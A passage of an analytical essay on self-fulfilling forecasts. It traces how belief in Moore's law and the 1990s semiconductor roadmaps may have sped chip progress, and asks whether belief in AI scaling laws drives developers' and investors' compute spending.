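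There can also be several fixed points. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding traffic are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. If all the depositors are trackers and fully believe the forecaster, either "everyone will withdraw" or "nobody will withdraw" can come true, so the choice of forecast determines what happens to the bank.

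Forecasters can also reach a fixed point without understanding R. Suppose that each year's compute forecast repeats the previous year's purchases. If purchases start at 40, they will rise to 60, then 70, then 75, and so on towards 80. The errors shrink every year, so the forecaster may seem to be getting better at understanding the market. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the study of a similar process to machine learning. In that process, a predictive model influences the people it makes predictions about, and its owner regularly retrains it on the new data. If retraining no longer changes the model, it is "performatively stable", meaning that it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces.

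Perdomo and colleagues worked out when retraining settles down in this way. Roughly, people must not react too strongly to a change in the model. The compute forecasts converge because each extra unit forecast adds only half a unit of purchases. If it added more than one, forecasts and purchases would keep pushing each other up. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data that result from using a stable model give its owner no reason to change it, even if a different model would have predicted better. They also distinguish two ways of predicting well. A video platform can learn what its viewers like, or it can steer them by displaying a video so prominently that they watch it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes its aim as finding algorithms that work well on the data their own models bring about.

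### Targets, plans and coordination points

A published number can influence events without being a prediction. A target is a result somebody is trying to reach, and a manager may set one without expecting to reach it. A plan is a decision about what the planner will do. Newstead (2009), in *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff*, gives the example of a teacher who knows what she is about to write on the board because she has planned it. She doesn't have to observe herself and predict her next move.

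The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* Newstead interprets, illustrated the difference with two lists. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he puts in his basket. Suppose both lists include butter, but the basket contains margarine. The shopper has bought the wrong thing and can correct his mistake by fetching the butter, whereas the detective has written the wrong thing and has to correct his list. As Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, puts it, the lists differ in their "direction of fit". Frost (2012) rejects that phrase because it makes thinking about facts and deciding what to do look like mirror images. He keeps Anscombe's distinction between mistakes in judgment and mistakes in performance, which is enough to tell a forecast from a plan.

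A chart of compute growth can serve as a forecast or as a plan. If developers buy less compute than the chart projected, an analyst using it as a forecast revises the chart, while a company using it as a plan orders more chips. The chart alone doesn't show how people are using it, so an observer has to watch what they do when purchases don't match it.

A coordination point is a choice that people make because they expect others to make it too. British drivers, for example, keep left because they expect other drivers to keep left. Biggs doesn't count this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the drivers understand why it works. In his view, at least some participants must mistake a result of their own belief for an independent fact, as depositors do when they conclude that their bank was unsound all along. This condition fits Merton's examples, but it would leave out an industry roadmap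 whose users all know that it works only because they follow it. Their expectations still cause the outcome, so the counterfactual test gives the same answer whether or not they know this.

Targets, plans and predictions can also overlap. If a carmaker announces that it will sell 100,000 cars, its sales staff may treat the figure as a target, while its suppliers may treat it as a prediction. If the suppliers believe it, they may expand their factories and help to fulfil it by making the extra parts those sales require.

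### Grades of performativity

Sociologists call it performativity when using a model or theory changes the world it describes. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, distinguished several grades of performativity in a 2006 book on financial models. Mäki (2013) quotes his definitions in *Performativity*. They are about economics but also apply to scaling laws.

| Grade | Meaning | Possible example with a scaling law |
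|---|---|---|
| Generic | People use the theory. | A developer looks up the best model size for its budget. |
| Effective | Its use makes a difference. | The developer builds a smaller model than it had intended. |
| Barnesian (after the sociologist Barry Barnes) | Its use makes the world more like the theory. | As developers adopt the rule, their models come closer to the lowest loss possible for their compute. |
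| Counterperformative | Its use makes the world less like the theory. | Developers scale up until they run out of new text, and later models fall short of a curve that assumed new text. |

MacKenzie's main example of the Barnesian grade is the Black–Scholes model, a formula for the price of options. An option is the right to buy or sell something, such as shares, at a fixed price later on. In the 1970s, traders used sheets of prices calculated with the formula and sold by the economist Fischer Black, and for a time market prices moved closer to the model's. In *Counterperformativity*, MacKenzie and Bamford distinguish the last grade from ordinary failure. Markets seldom behave exactly as a model describes, but a model is counterperformative only if using it undermines its assumptions.

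Mäki notes that a theory can influence markets, as theories of the Barnesian grade do, and still describe them correctly. He also contrasts the Black–Scholes model with a promise, which is made just by saying "I promise". The formula affects prices only if people learn it, trust it and trade on it. Ortmann, in *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?*, finds the lower grades hard to separate, because a trader who adopts a new formula has already changed the market a little. He prefers to ask how far publishing a claim changes its subject in a way that affects whether the claim is true. He calls this "referent malleability". For example, an economist who calls a bank unstable may well destabilise it, whereas astronomers do not affect Pluto by reclassifying it.

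The word has since acquired much broader meanings. *The modes of performativity* (Unal, Polillo and colleagues, including MacKenzie, 2025) analyses 6,741 works that use it, in fields from geography to gender studies, and defines it as any "representational intervention" that affects devices, people, networks or other representations. That definition is too broad to distinguish a self-fulfilling curve from an ordinary one. The opposite extreme is the claim, which MacKenzie himself calls crude, that any arbitrary formula would have worked if people with enough authority had proposed it. Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, warns that because markets consist of human actions, it is easy to show that ideas influence them in some way. The compute trend likewise consists of purchases, so beliefs of some kind must have influenced it. The interesting question is whether the trend would have been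 different without belief in this particular curve.

### Four cases

The carbon dioxide record is the clearest case of a trend that would have been much the same if nobody had measured it. Power stations and cars would have emitted carbon dioxide even if Keeling had never set up his instruments. Governments cite the measurements when they try to cut emissions, so the concentration might be slightly higher today without the record, which would make the published curve weakly self-defeating.

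A published sales target is a different case. If the carmaker had kept its figure of 100,000 from its own staff, they would probably have sold fewer cars. The target affects sales by giving staff something to work towards, even if they don't believe they will reach it. If the company sells only 80,000, its managers will treat this as a failure of the sales effort. The target is a self-fulfilling prediction only to the extent that people like the suppliers act because they expect the sales to happen.

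In Merton's parable, the bank run easily passes the test, because the bank would have survived without the rumour. The evidence from real bank runs is less clear. Biggs reviews studies of American banks before federal deposit insurance and finds good evidence that runs forced sound banks to suspend withdrawals. Some states insured deposits in the 1920s, which gave depositors less reason to act on a rumour, and researchers estimate that the insurance halved the number of suspensions due to runs. But many suspended banks reopened, and there is little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks. Even in the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting of Merton's parable, the banks that failed were already weaker before the panic than those that survived.

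Publishing a scaling law doesn't change the loss that a given training run reaches, but it may influence how much compute developers buy. If nobody had ever published one, a developer that trained a model of the same size on the same amount of text, with the same methods, would still get the same loss, because the training algorithm works the same way whatever people believe. But without a curve to show what it would get for its money, the developer might have bought less compute, or bought it later.

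### A price list for compute

A scaling law therefore predicts the loss a developer can reach with a given amount of compute, but not whether anyone will invest in that compute. The 2022 rule might even deter some investors, since under it a thousandfold increase in compute reduces the loss by only about a fifth.

Black's option sheets were also price lists, and using them did change prices. Traders could make the listed prices true by agreeing to buy and sell at them, just as a shop can by honouring its own list. Nobody can set a neural network's loss by agreement, so in Ortmann's terms the loss at a given amount of compute is hardly malleable, whereas option prices are highly malleable.

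Financial returns are more like the option prices. In 1920 Charles Ponzi, a Boston swindler, promised investors a 50 percent profit in 45 days from a trade in postal coupons that he never carried out. Biggs recounts that Ponzi paid early investors with later investors' money, so belief in the scheme did produce the promised returns for a few months, while investment quadrupled every month. Share prices in a boom can also rise partly because buyers expect them to. Self-fulfilling expectations could therefore bring an AI company money, but its next model's training loss would still depend on the training itself. Either the share price or the scaling law can fail without the other, so a crash in AI shares would not show that the scaling law was wrong.

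Belief in scaling laws has some influence on the losses of real models. It guided the design of Chinchilla, and it prompts engineers to repair training runs that fall behind the forecast, but in both cases it helped people get closer to a loss that was already achievable. Investment attracted by the curves may also pay for research into better training methods. Those methods would have a new curve that reaches the same loss with less compute, but the old curve would still be correct for the old methods.

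The compute trend is the main part of AI scaling that belief can help bring about. A forecast that leading developers will use ten times as much compute in two years could persuade chip makers to expand their factories, lenders to finance data centres and rival developers to place orders. Each decision would make the forecast more likely to come true. A prediction that AI models will reach a certain loss by 2030 could also be self-fulfilling, because adding a date to a scaling law means predicting how much compute people will buy by then.

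## Whether Moore's law caused the progress it predicted

Moore's law predicts that the number of components on a chip will keep doubling at regular intervals. Unlike a scaling law, it has therefore always predicted what an industry will do by a given year. Chip makers kept roughly to it for about five decades, and cheaper transistors are one reason a fixed sum buys more compute than it used to. Moore came to call it a self-fulfilling prophecy. By the counterfactual test, that description is right only to the extent that chips would have improved more slowly if nobody had believed in the law.

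### A forecast about cost

In 1965 Gordon Moore was director of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, which made integrated circuits, or chips, with many electronic components on one piece of silicon. His article *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) was mainly about the cheapest way to make them. Every chip needed a package, however simple its circuit, so adding components spread the cost of the package over more of them. But each extra component could turn out faulty and ruin the whole chip. The cost per component was therefore lowest when a chip had neither too few components nor too many.

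In an invented example, a chip costs 10 dollars to make and each component has a 2 percent chance of ruining it. With n components, the average cost of each working component is:

10 / (n × 0.98ⁿ)

The cost per component comes to $1.22 on a chip with 10 components, $0.55 with 50 and $2.84 with 200. It is lowest at about 50 components, where Moore also put it in 1965. If engineers reduced the chance of a fault to 0.1 percent, the cost per component would be lowest at about 1,000 components, the number Moore expected by 1970.

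Moore estimated that the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component had been doubling about every year. The Computer History Museum's *1965* reports that he drew a line through five points, for chips developed between 1959 and 1964, and extended it to 1975. Sixteen doublings from one component in 1959 give 65,536, close to Moore's forecast of 65,000. Components were already small enough for that many to fit into a quarter of a square inch. Increasing the share of chips that worked would take engineering effort but no fundamental research, and he expected companies to make that effort as far as it was profitable. His forecast depended on the profit from cheaper circuits, and he did not propose it as a schedule for anyone to follow.

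### The law changes

Ten years later Moore was at Intel, which he had co-founded, and the number of components had grown about as he had predicted. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), he divided the growth since 1959 into three factors:

65,000 ≈ 20 × 32 × 100

The largest chips had about 20 times the area, and finer lines allowed 32 times as many components in the same space. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverness in design, such as leaving less of the surface for insulation and wiring. He thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. If the other two factors kept growing at their old rates, the number of components would double about every 21 months. Moore suggested that the rate might approach a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

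Moore expected the slowdown to be gradual, partly because of a very dense new kind of memory that Intel and others were developing. These memories proved too sensitive to natural background radiation, and the slowdown came almost immediately. Chips in the late 1970s had fewer components than he had forecast, although he was right about the new doubling time.

Other people then changed the law further as attention moved to DRAM, a computer's working memory. Manufacturers introduced a new generation with four times the capacity about every three years, which amounts to doubling every 18 months. Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, describes how engineers and the press adopted this rate as Moore's law. Moore told Scientific American in *Gordon E. Moore*, "I never said 18 months".

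| Version | What doubles | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965 | Components on the chip with the lowest cost per component | 1 year |
| Moore, 1975 | Components on the most complex chips | 2 years, from about 1980 |
| Memory version | Capacity of a memory chip | 18 months |
| Popular version | Computer performance | 18 months |

The memory chips were also getting larger. Their density per square millimetre doubled only about every 26 months between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s. An observer could therefore choose between several doubling times by choosing what to measure.

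Moore's 1975 chart also made the growth look smoother by omitting all chips from 1965 to 1968. Moore explained in 1979 that it had been hard to find products from those years that came close to the potential limit. Omitting those chips made sense for a chart of what manufacturers could make, but the chips they sold would have fallen below the line. Robert Noyce, Intel's other co-founder, reprinted the chart in two magazines in 1977 as a general record of circuit complexity, and many readers learned about the law from his articles. Scaling plots that include only properly trained models are selective in a similar way.

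Chips improved enormously, whichever version of Moore's law one uses. But in the early years, progress matched the law closely partly because people changed the law and left out the chips that fell short. The close match in those years is therefore weak evidence that companies were following the law.

### When companies began to plan by it

Moore later said he didn't think anybody was planning a business around his forecast in 1975. In an interview with Fortune (2002), he said the law had not been Intel's driving force at first. The company had advanced its technology as fast as made sense and ended up close to the curve. It had deliberately pushed to stay on the curve only over the "last few generations of technology". Andy Grove, who ran Intel for many years, recalled that the company had never made the law part of its mission but "just took it for granted".

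Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, gives Moore a much more active role, arguing that he designed the law as a tool to drive innovation, sell chips and beat competitors. Intel could stay on the curve only if other companies developed the necessary materials and machines, so Moore and his associates promoted the law throughout the industry. Both accounts may be partly right, since a manager can use a forecast to persuade suppliers without using it to set the pace of his own engineers. Moore was recalling events from decades earlier, whereas Lécuyer could consult Moore's papers. If Moore's memory is accurate, though, the first decade of growth owed little to anyone's belief in the law.

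By the 1980s companies had a better reason to follow Moore's law. Flamm describes a "self-reinforcing expectations mechanism", in which each company planned to introduce new memory chips every three years because it expected its competitors to do so. The companies might have made more money on a slower schedule, but only if they had all slowed down. Moore gave Scientific American much the same explanation, saying that companies know they have to stay on the curve to remain competitive. He also called the law the best thing he had ever done for Japan's chip industry, because once Japanese companies had seen the pattern in memory chips, they could "multiply by four as well as any of us".

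The 64-kilobit memory chip, introduced around 1980, shows how competition kept the industry on schedule. Most American manufacturers tried to use new techniques they would need for the following generation, and ran into delays. Japanese manufacturers upgraded their previous design instead and reached the market almost two years earlier. Without them, the generation would probably have been late. The Japanese companies were trying to win customers rather than prove Moore right, but they knew from the pattern he had described which chip those customers would want next and roughly when.

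### The roadmaps

The best evidence that planning changed the rate of progress comes from the 1990s. In 1987 American chip makers, worried about losing ground to Japan, formed a research consortium called SEMATECH, and the US Defense Department agreed to pay half its costs. *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) describes how SEMATECH's early planning workshops led to industry roadmaps, which are shared plans for the technical targets the industry must meet by each year.

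In 1991 a government advisory committee held a workshop on making chips with features of 0.12 micrometres by 2000, about a generation ahead of existing forecasts. Industry experts generally thought this was possible but questioned whether going faster would be worth the cost. The Semiconductor Industry Association then formed a technology committee under Moore, which organised a broader plan. In November 1992 about 200 people from industry, universities and government met in Texas for three days and worked out what five successive generations of chips would require, up to 2007. They also divided up the cost of processing a wafer, the disc of silicon on which manufacturers make many chips at once, and allotted 35 percent to lithography, which uses light to print the circuit patterns.

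When the group updated the roadmap in 1994, it assumed that the complexity of chips would continue to quadruple every three years. Many experts doubted this, but the participants could not agree on how progress would slow, so the organisers used Moore's law as a default for the next 15 years. According to Spencer and Seidel, many organisations used the roadmap to plan their own development and decide where to invest. SEMATECH adopted it as its strategic plan, and the US government used it to help set research priorities.

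New technology nodes then arrived sooner than planned. A node is one generation of chip-making equipment and processes, which produces smaller features than the last. The 1994 roadmap scheduled new nodes three years apart, as they had been since the 1970s. The actual dates come from Flamm and from a talk by Bill Spencer of SEMATECH, summarised in the National Research Council's *Semiconductors* (2002).

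| Node (nanometres) | Year planned in 1994 | Year introduced |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | 1995 | 1995 |
| 250 | 1998 | 1997 |
| 180 | 2001 | 1999 |
| 130 | 2004 | 2001 |

Flamm (2018), in *Measuring Moore’s Law*, calculates what the faster pace meant for costs. A new node usually makes the smallest features 30 percent narrower. A transistor then takes up about half the area, since 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The cost of processing a given area of silicon stayed roughly constant over the long run, because larger wafers offset the higher cost of each new process. The cost of making a transistor therefore halves with every node:

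- One node every three years: 1 − 0.5^(1/3) ≈ 21 percent cheaper each year
- One node every two years: 1 − 0.5^(1/2) ≈ 29 percent cheaper each year

After 12 years, a transistor would cost one sixteenth as much at the old pace and one sixty-fourth as much at the new one. These figures assume idealised steps, and actual costs and prices could differ. Memory chip and Intel processor prices fell by more than 60 percent a year in the late 1990s, which Flamm attributes partly to temporary causes such as strong competition and swings in demand. If Intel's own figures are accurate, however, the area per transistor shrank by only 38 percent with each node from 130 to 22 nanometres. At two-year intervals and with constant processing costs, that would make transistors about 21 percent cheaper each year, no better than full-sized steps every three years.

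Spencer asked in his talk why the industry had chosen a two-year cycle. He had no technical answer and could say only that some of the companies had discussed it and concluded that a faster cycle was "possible and therefore desirable". The decision put great pressure on equipment suppliers, which now had to produce a new generation of machines every two years. If Spencer was right, the companies chose the two-year pace from several possible ones rather than discovering that it was natural to the technology.

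### Other explanations for the faster pace

A shared schedule could plausibly speed up progress in chip making. A new generation of manufacturing technology needs new lithography machines, light-sensitive chemicals, etching tools and measuring instruments, which come from different suppliers. A supplier that finishes its machine early may not be able to sell it until everything else is ready. If all the suppliers expect the same date, each can invest with less risk. Flamm concludes that explicit coordination apparently sped up innovation for more than a decade.

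The published dates suggest, however, that companies did not simply follow the roadmap. The 250-nanometre node came a year early, when the roadmap still had three-year intervals. The 1997 edition moved to two years for the next node, but the 1999 edition planned a return to three. Manufacturers ignored that and introduced the 130-nanometre node in 2001. The roadmap may still have encouraged them to go faster. If everyone expects a node in 1998, a company that is ready in 1997 gets a year's lead. SEMATECH had also decided in 1992 to shorten the time between generations, though the published dates did not yet reflect this. Flamm thinks it may be impossible to separate the effect of joint planning from that of the announcement itself, which could have made suppliers expect a faster cycle and prepare for it.

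Intel had its own reason to speed up. It stopped making memory chips in 1985, and by the late 1980s its manufacturing was well behind that of the best memory makers. According to Flamm, it introduced the 1,000-nanometre node two years after them and the 800-nanometre node three years after. Intel began adopting new nodes every two years while the rest of the industry was still on a three-year cycle, and it caught up in 1997. A chart of Intel's products would therefore show two-year intervals even if the roadmap had made no difference to the industry's leaders. But catching up cannot explain why Intel kept this pace until 2014, or why the leading edge moved faster after 1997.

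Competition is another possible cause. Korean companies had become major chip makers by the 1990s and Taiwanese ones were growing rapidly, so American companies had good reason to introduce new technology sooner. But competition can't be the whole explanation, because Japanese companies had competed fiercely in the 1980s without ending the three-year cycle. The larger number of rivals may have made the difference, or suppliers may have needed a common plan to keep up with the competition. The industry never had the additional rivals and the common plan separately, so its history can't show which explanation is right.

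Even the date of the change is uncertain. Early roadmaps put the start of the two-year cycle in 1995, while editions after 2004 put it in 1998. Flamm finds the evidence for the mid-1990s more persuasive. The date matters because new lithography machines take years to develop. In 1987 and 1988, SEMATECH's planners thought they had to decide quickly to be ready for 1993. Much of the equipment for a node introduced in 1997 must therefore have been in development by about 1992, when the first roadmap was just being written. The roadmaps would have had much more time to cause a change in 1998, whereas an earlier change would owe more to decisions that companies and SEMATECH had already made.

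### How the two-year cycle ended

The two-year cycle ended in 2014 with the 14-nanometre node. Flamm reports that in 2018 Intel expected no products from its next node before the end of that year, so the interval had grown to about four years. In 2007 Intel named its product schedule "tick-tock", with a new manufacturing process one year and an improved processor design the next. It acknowledged in its 2016 annual report that this schedule had ended. Intel and other companies had reportedly withdrawn from the international roadmap around 2012.

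Intel slowed down because its new process was late, not because it had lost faith in the two-year cycle. It had built its marketing around the cycle and had every reason to continue. The end of the cycle therefore shows the separate effects of belief and ability more clearly than anything in the 1990s, when companies both wanted a faster pace and could achieve it.

Something similar happened with larger wafers. The last increase in diameter, to 300 millimetres, came around 2002. In 2005 Intel's chief manufacturing technologist presented a chart in which 450-millimetre wafers arrived with the 22-nanometre node and reduced processing costs again. Intel introduced that node in 2012 without the larger wafers, and by 2018 it was doubtful they would ever arrive. The leading company had made its expectation public years in advance, but that was not enough to get the necessary machines and factories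 built.

### A law that companies made for themselves

The historian David Brock compares Moore's law to legislation, a view that Cyrus Mody, another historian, explains in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*. In Brock's view, the industry's leading institutions in effect agreed to maintain the law as a common target. Companies such as Intel had moved away from doing their own long-range research and relied on equipment makers, universities and consortia. These organisations depended on one another but did not know exactly what the others were doing, so they needed a way to coordinate.

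Kevin Kelly, a former editor of the magazine *Wired*, takes nearly the opposite position. He argues that the law is inherent in the materials of microelectronics, and that people can do little to speed it up and perhaps not much to slow it down. The change from a three-year cycle to a two-year one is evidence against this, unless materials happened to become easier to work with just then. But the comparison with legislation is also imperfect, because the organisers of the roadmap, unlike a legislature, could not enforce what they published. The industry ignored its own plan to return to three years, and after 2014 no agreement among companies could restore the two-year cycle.

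Mody compares Moore's law with economics, which MacKenzie described as "an engine, not a camera", meaning that it shapes what it describes. Mody also points out that the people who maintained the law felt subject to it. Even the chief executive of a chip maker had little choice, because he believed that his suppliers and competitors were committed to the same schedule. A company that slowed down alone would have lost customers to the rest, though none would have fallen behind if they had all slowed down together. Each company was constrained by what it expected the others to do, and AI developers may feel bound by their own race in the same way.

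### Progress without a famous law

Many products have become steadily cheaper without any well-known prediction to guide their makers. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected cost or price data for 66 technologies and found statistically significant improvement in 53 of them. Costs tended to fall exponentially, but at very different rates.

| Technology | Approximate fall in cost per year |
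|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 57 percent |
| Hard disk drives | 44 percent |
| Transistors | 39 percent |
| DRAM | 36 percent |
| Laser diodes | 30 percent |
| Polyester fibre | 11 percent |
| Solar modules | 10 percent |
| Milk (US) | 2 percent |

Polyester costs fell by a tenth every year without a prediction like Moore's for manufacturers to follow. Regular exponential progress is therefore weak evidence that people are following a prediction. However, Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies because they had improved, so the sample cannot show how common such progress is. They left out, for example, crude oil, which showed no significant fall in price, and nuclear electricity, which became more expensive.

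The technologies that improved fastest are also less independent of Moore's law than they seem. Hard disks store data magnetically rather than in transistors, but Spencer believed their prices fell largely because they had to compete with ever cheaper memory chips. Apart from DNA sequencing, everything in the sample that improved by 30 percent or more a year was computer or electronic hardware. The comparison makes it likely that chips would have improved exponentially without the law, but we can't infer from it how fast.

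Farmer and Lafond's model also suggests a way to look for the effect of a target. They describe the cost of a technology, p, like this:

log p(t) = log p(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper, and n(t) is a random disturbance. In this model, a technology does not catch up after a bad year, so its later costs start from a higher level. Companies aiming for a fixed curve would probably work harder after a bad year until they were back on it. On average, the model forecast costs better than a fixed line did. But most of the individual series were too short for a reliable test, so the result is only weak evidence about chips in particular.

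### Experience and time

Walden Rhines, the former head of the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics, argues that the steady pace instead reflects an ordinary learning curve, in which manufacturers become more efficient as they gain experience, according to Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*. If costs fall by 20 percent each time a company doubles the total number of units it has made, and that total doubles every year, then costs fall by 20 percent a year. A chart of cost against time would then look like Moore's law, whether or not anyone believed in it.

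Learning curves are difficult to test because falling costs also attract more buyers. And if total output grows exponentially, experience and time increase together, so nobody can tell which is reducing the cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, avoided both problems by studying American military production in the Second World War. The armed forces ordered what they needed for the fighting, whether or not it was becoming cheaper, and production rose sharply and then fell. Ford's output of one armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had fallen sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car continued to decline.

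The researchers used three sets of data, including 152 monthly records of the labour needed to make ships, aircraft and vehicles. In those records, labour per unit fell by about 6.6 percent a month while total output to date grew by about 20 percent. They estimated that each 1 percent increase in total output reduced labour per unit by about 0.22 percent, so experience explains about 4.4 points of the monthly decline. The other 2.2 points reflect a time trend, meaning improvement that continued regardless of how much a factory had made. The time trend accounted for 33 percent of the decline in these records, 60 percent in data on the unit costs of more than 500 products, and 54 percent in contract prices. On average, experience and time contributed about equally.

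These proportions vary a lot between products and may not apply to chips. Wartime factories mostly made large numbers of a fixed design, whereas chip makers keep changing theirs. In the contract data, the effect of experience disappeared when the researchers allowed each category its own time trend, although the estimates were imprecise. The study also doesn't measure research spending on each product. It does show fairly well that more orders can make a product cheaper, even when the orders have nothing to do with a cost forecast. A belief that persuades companies to invest and produce more could have the same effect. It would have less influence on improvements that come from elsewhere, such as better materials or methods developed in other industries.

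### How much a roadmap can change

The change of pace in the 1990s gives a rough upper limit for the effect of the chip roadmaps. Going from 350 to 14 nanometres takes nine steps of 30 percent, and the industry took them in 19 years, from 1995 to 2014. At the old pace of three years per step, it would have reached 14 nanometres in 2022. Even if the roadmaps caused all of the speedup, they brought 14-nanometre chips forward by about eight years. Each step nominally doubles the density, so the chips of 2014 were nominally 512 times as dense as those of 1995. At the old pace, they would have been about 64 times as dense.

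The real contribution was probably smaller, because competition and Intel's effort to catch up also played a part. But the calculation assumes the three-year pace, which shared expectations may have helped to maintain in the 1980s. Without Moore's law, memory makers would still have wanted to sell cheaper chips, but they might have introduced them less regularly and with less confidence that the necessary machines would be ready.

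A roadmap is most useful when many companies have to finish different parts of the same job at the same time. It can shorten the wait between steps that engineers already know how to take and persuade suppliers to start work before they have firm orders. It cannot make a delayed manufacturing process work, and companies still moved faster than the published dates when they saw an advantage in doing so.

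## Whether belief in scaling laws drives AI spending

Chip makers kept up a fast pace partly because each expected the others to do so. AI developers may be in a similar loop that starts with the scaling law. The curve predicts a lower loss for more compute, and a developer uses that prediction to raise money. It buys the compute and trains a larger model, which reaches about the predicted loss. The developer can then tell investors that scaling still works and ask for more money. By the counterfactual test, belief in the curve drives this spending only if companies would have spent less, or spent later, without the curve.

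### What developers tell investors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described most of this loop in a blog post, *Three Observations* (2025). He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. He added that a developer could apparently spend "arbitrary amounts of money" and get predictable gains, and that he saw "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future". A few months earlier, in his essay *The Intelligence Age*, he wrote that deep learning "got predictably better with scale, and we dedicated increasing resources to it".

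OpenAI needs investors, so Altman had an interest in saying this whether or not he believed it. Dario Amodei's account of founding Anthropic is better evidence that developers acted on the belief. Contrary Research quotes him saying that a group at OpenAI, after building GPT-2 and GPT-3, thought models would keep improving with more compute and that there was "almost no end to this". They also thought that scaling alone would not make a model safe, and they left OpenAI with both ideas in mind. Amodei was one of Kaplan's co-authors on the 2020 paper, so he knew the curve well when he acted on it. He was recalling the decision afterwards, though, and a founder may prefer to describe his motives as intellectual rather than commercial.

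The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many developers and investors treat scaling laws as useful guidance for major investment decisions. It does not estimate how much less anyone would have invested without that guidance.

A company that wants to sell shares to the public must describe its business and risks in a prospectus, where misleading statements can lead to lawsuits. Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, quotes the company's statement that it depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". But the same sentence refers to deploying models as well as developing and training them. A company with many customers would need more compute to serve them whether or not it believed in scaling laws, so the statement is only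 weak evidence that this belief drives spending.

### From a lower loss to a profit

Investors can use a scaling law to predict the prediction error, or loss, that a model will reach for a given amount of spending, but not the economic value of that result. Altman separately claimed that the value of intelligence grows faster than exponentially as intelligence increases in equal steps. Without such a claim, the logarithmic relationship between resources and intelligence in his post would be a reason to stop spending, because each step costs many times as much as the last.

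In an invented example, each step up in intelligence takes ten times the spending of the last, and the first model costs 10 and is worth 20. The table shows each model's profit under different assumptions about its value.

| Spending on the model | Profit if each step adds 20 to the value | Profit if each step multiplies the value by 4 | Profit if each step multiplies the value by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
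| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | −60 | −20 | 300 |
| 1,000 | −940 | −680 | 7,000 |

If each tenfold increase in spending multiplies the value by four, the value grows exponentially, but the company still loses more and more money because its costs grow faster. To stay profitable in the long run, it needs the value to rise at least tenfold each time. Altman's post gives figures for the falling price of AI but none for the much more important claim about value.

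GPT-4.5 shows that a model can improve as predicted and still fail as an investment. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI discontinued it even though its technical improvements were consistent with scaling laws. OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5, which did better on several benchmarks, including one of PhD-level science questions. If investors had been relying only on larger pre-training runs, the discontinuation of GPT-4.5 should have worried them.

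By then, however, developers had other uses for compute, such as reinforcement learning and longer reasoning at answer time. Altman's version of the law already included compute for running a model as well as training it, whereas the 2020 curve covered only pre-training. Developers' claim to investors had become broader and harder to refute, because if a larger pre-training run disappointed, they could still argue that compute would improve results at another stage.

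### Growth before the curve

The growth in compute began well before anyone published a scaling law for language models. In *AI's Scale*, MacKenzie (2026) traces it to 2012, when an image-recognition system called AlexNet won an annual competition with an error rate 40 percent below its best conventional rival's. One of its creators trained it on two Nvidia graphics chips in his bedroom. Until about 2014, a typical research project used no more than eight such chips. Then technology companies adopted the method, and the number of chips per project rose quickly.

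MacKenzie cites a calculation by two Epoch AI researchers that the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since the early 2010s. At that rate, it would have grown by a factor of about 65,000 to 390,000 from 2012 to 2020. The paper by Kaplan and colleagues appeared in January 2020, so it cannot have started the trend.

Belief in scale is also older than the 2020 paper. Neural networks had performed poorly for decades, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of their main advocates, concluded that this had been "mainly a question of scale". Altman recalls that when OpenAI started in 2015, its founders had an almost "religious" belief that deep learning would keep getting better as models grew. In MacKenzie's account, the paper let OpenAI check a belief it was already acting on. So OpenAI would probably have trained larger models even if nobody had fitted a curve to the results.

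The curve may have mattered more once training became expensive. If the largest training run costs $1,000 at first and the cost triples every year, it reaches $729,000 after six years, which a university or company laboratory might be able to afford. After 12 years it reaches $531 million. That last figure is realistic. Bengio and colleagues put the compute for a current leading run at about $500 million and expect the next generation to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion.

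At these prices, a forecast can change a decision even when everyone involved already believes in AI. If a $500 million run has a 50 percent chance of producing a model worth $800 million and otherwise produces nothing of value, the expected loss is $100 million. If small experiments help raise that chance to 90 percent, the expected gain is $220 million. OpenAI used its scaling fit for GPT-4 in a similar way.

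The growth in AI compute does not show whether belief in scaling laws increased spending. Growth did not obviously speed up after 2020, so the belief may have had little effect. But rising costs might otherwise have slowed growth, in which case the belief could have helped keep it steady. Scaling laws probably had some influence after 2020 because the sums involved were so large, though a company could also have felt confident enough to continue just from the results of its previous models.

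### Who has to believe

Until 2026, the five companies that build most of the largest data centres together took in enough from their existing businesses to cover their capital spending, so the decision to spend rested mostly with their own executives and they had few outsiders to convince. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) adds up the capital spending of these hyperscalers, which are Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet. The total, which includes some spending unrelated to AI, rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, or about a third a year on average. He expects it to exceed $800 billion in 2026 and to be larger than the companies' combined operating cash flow for the first time.

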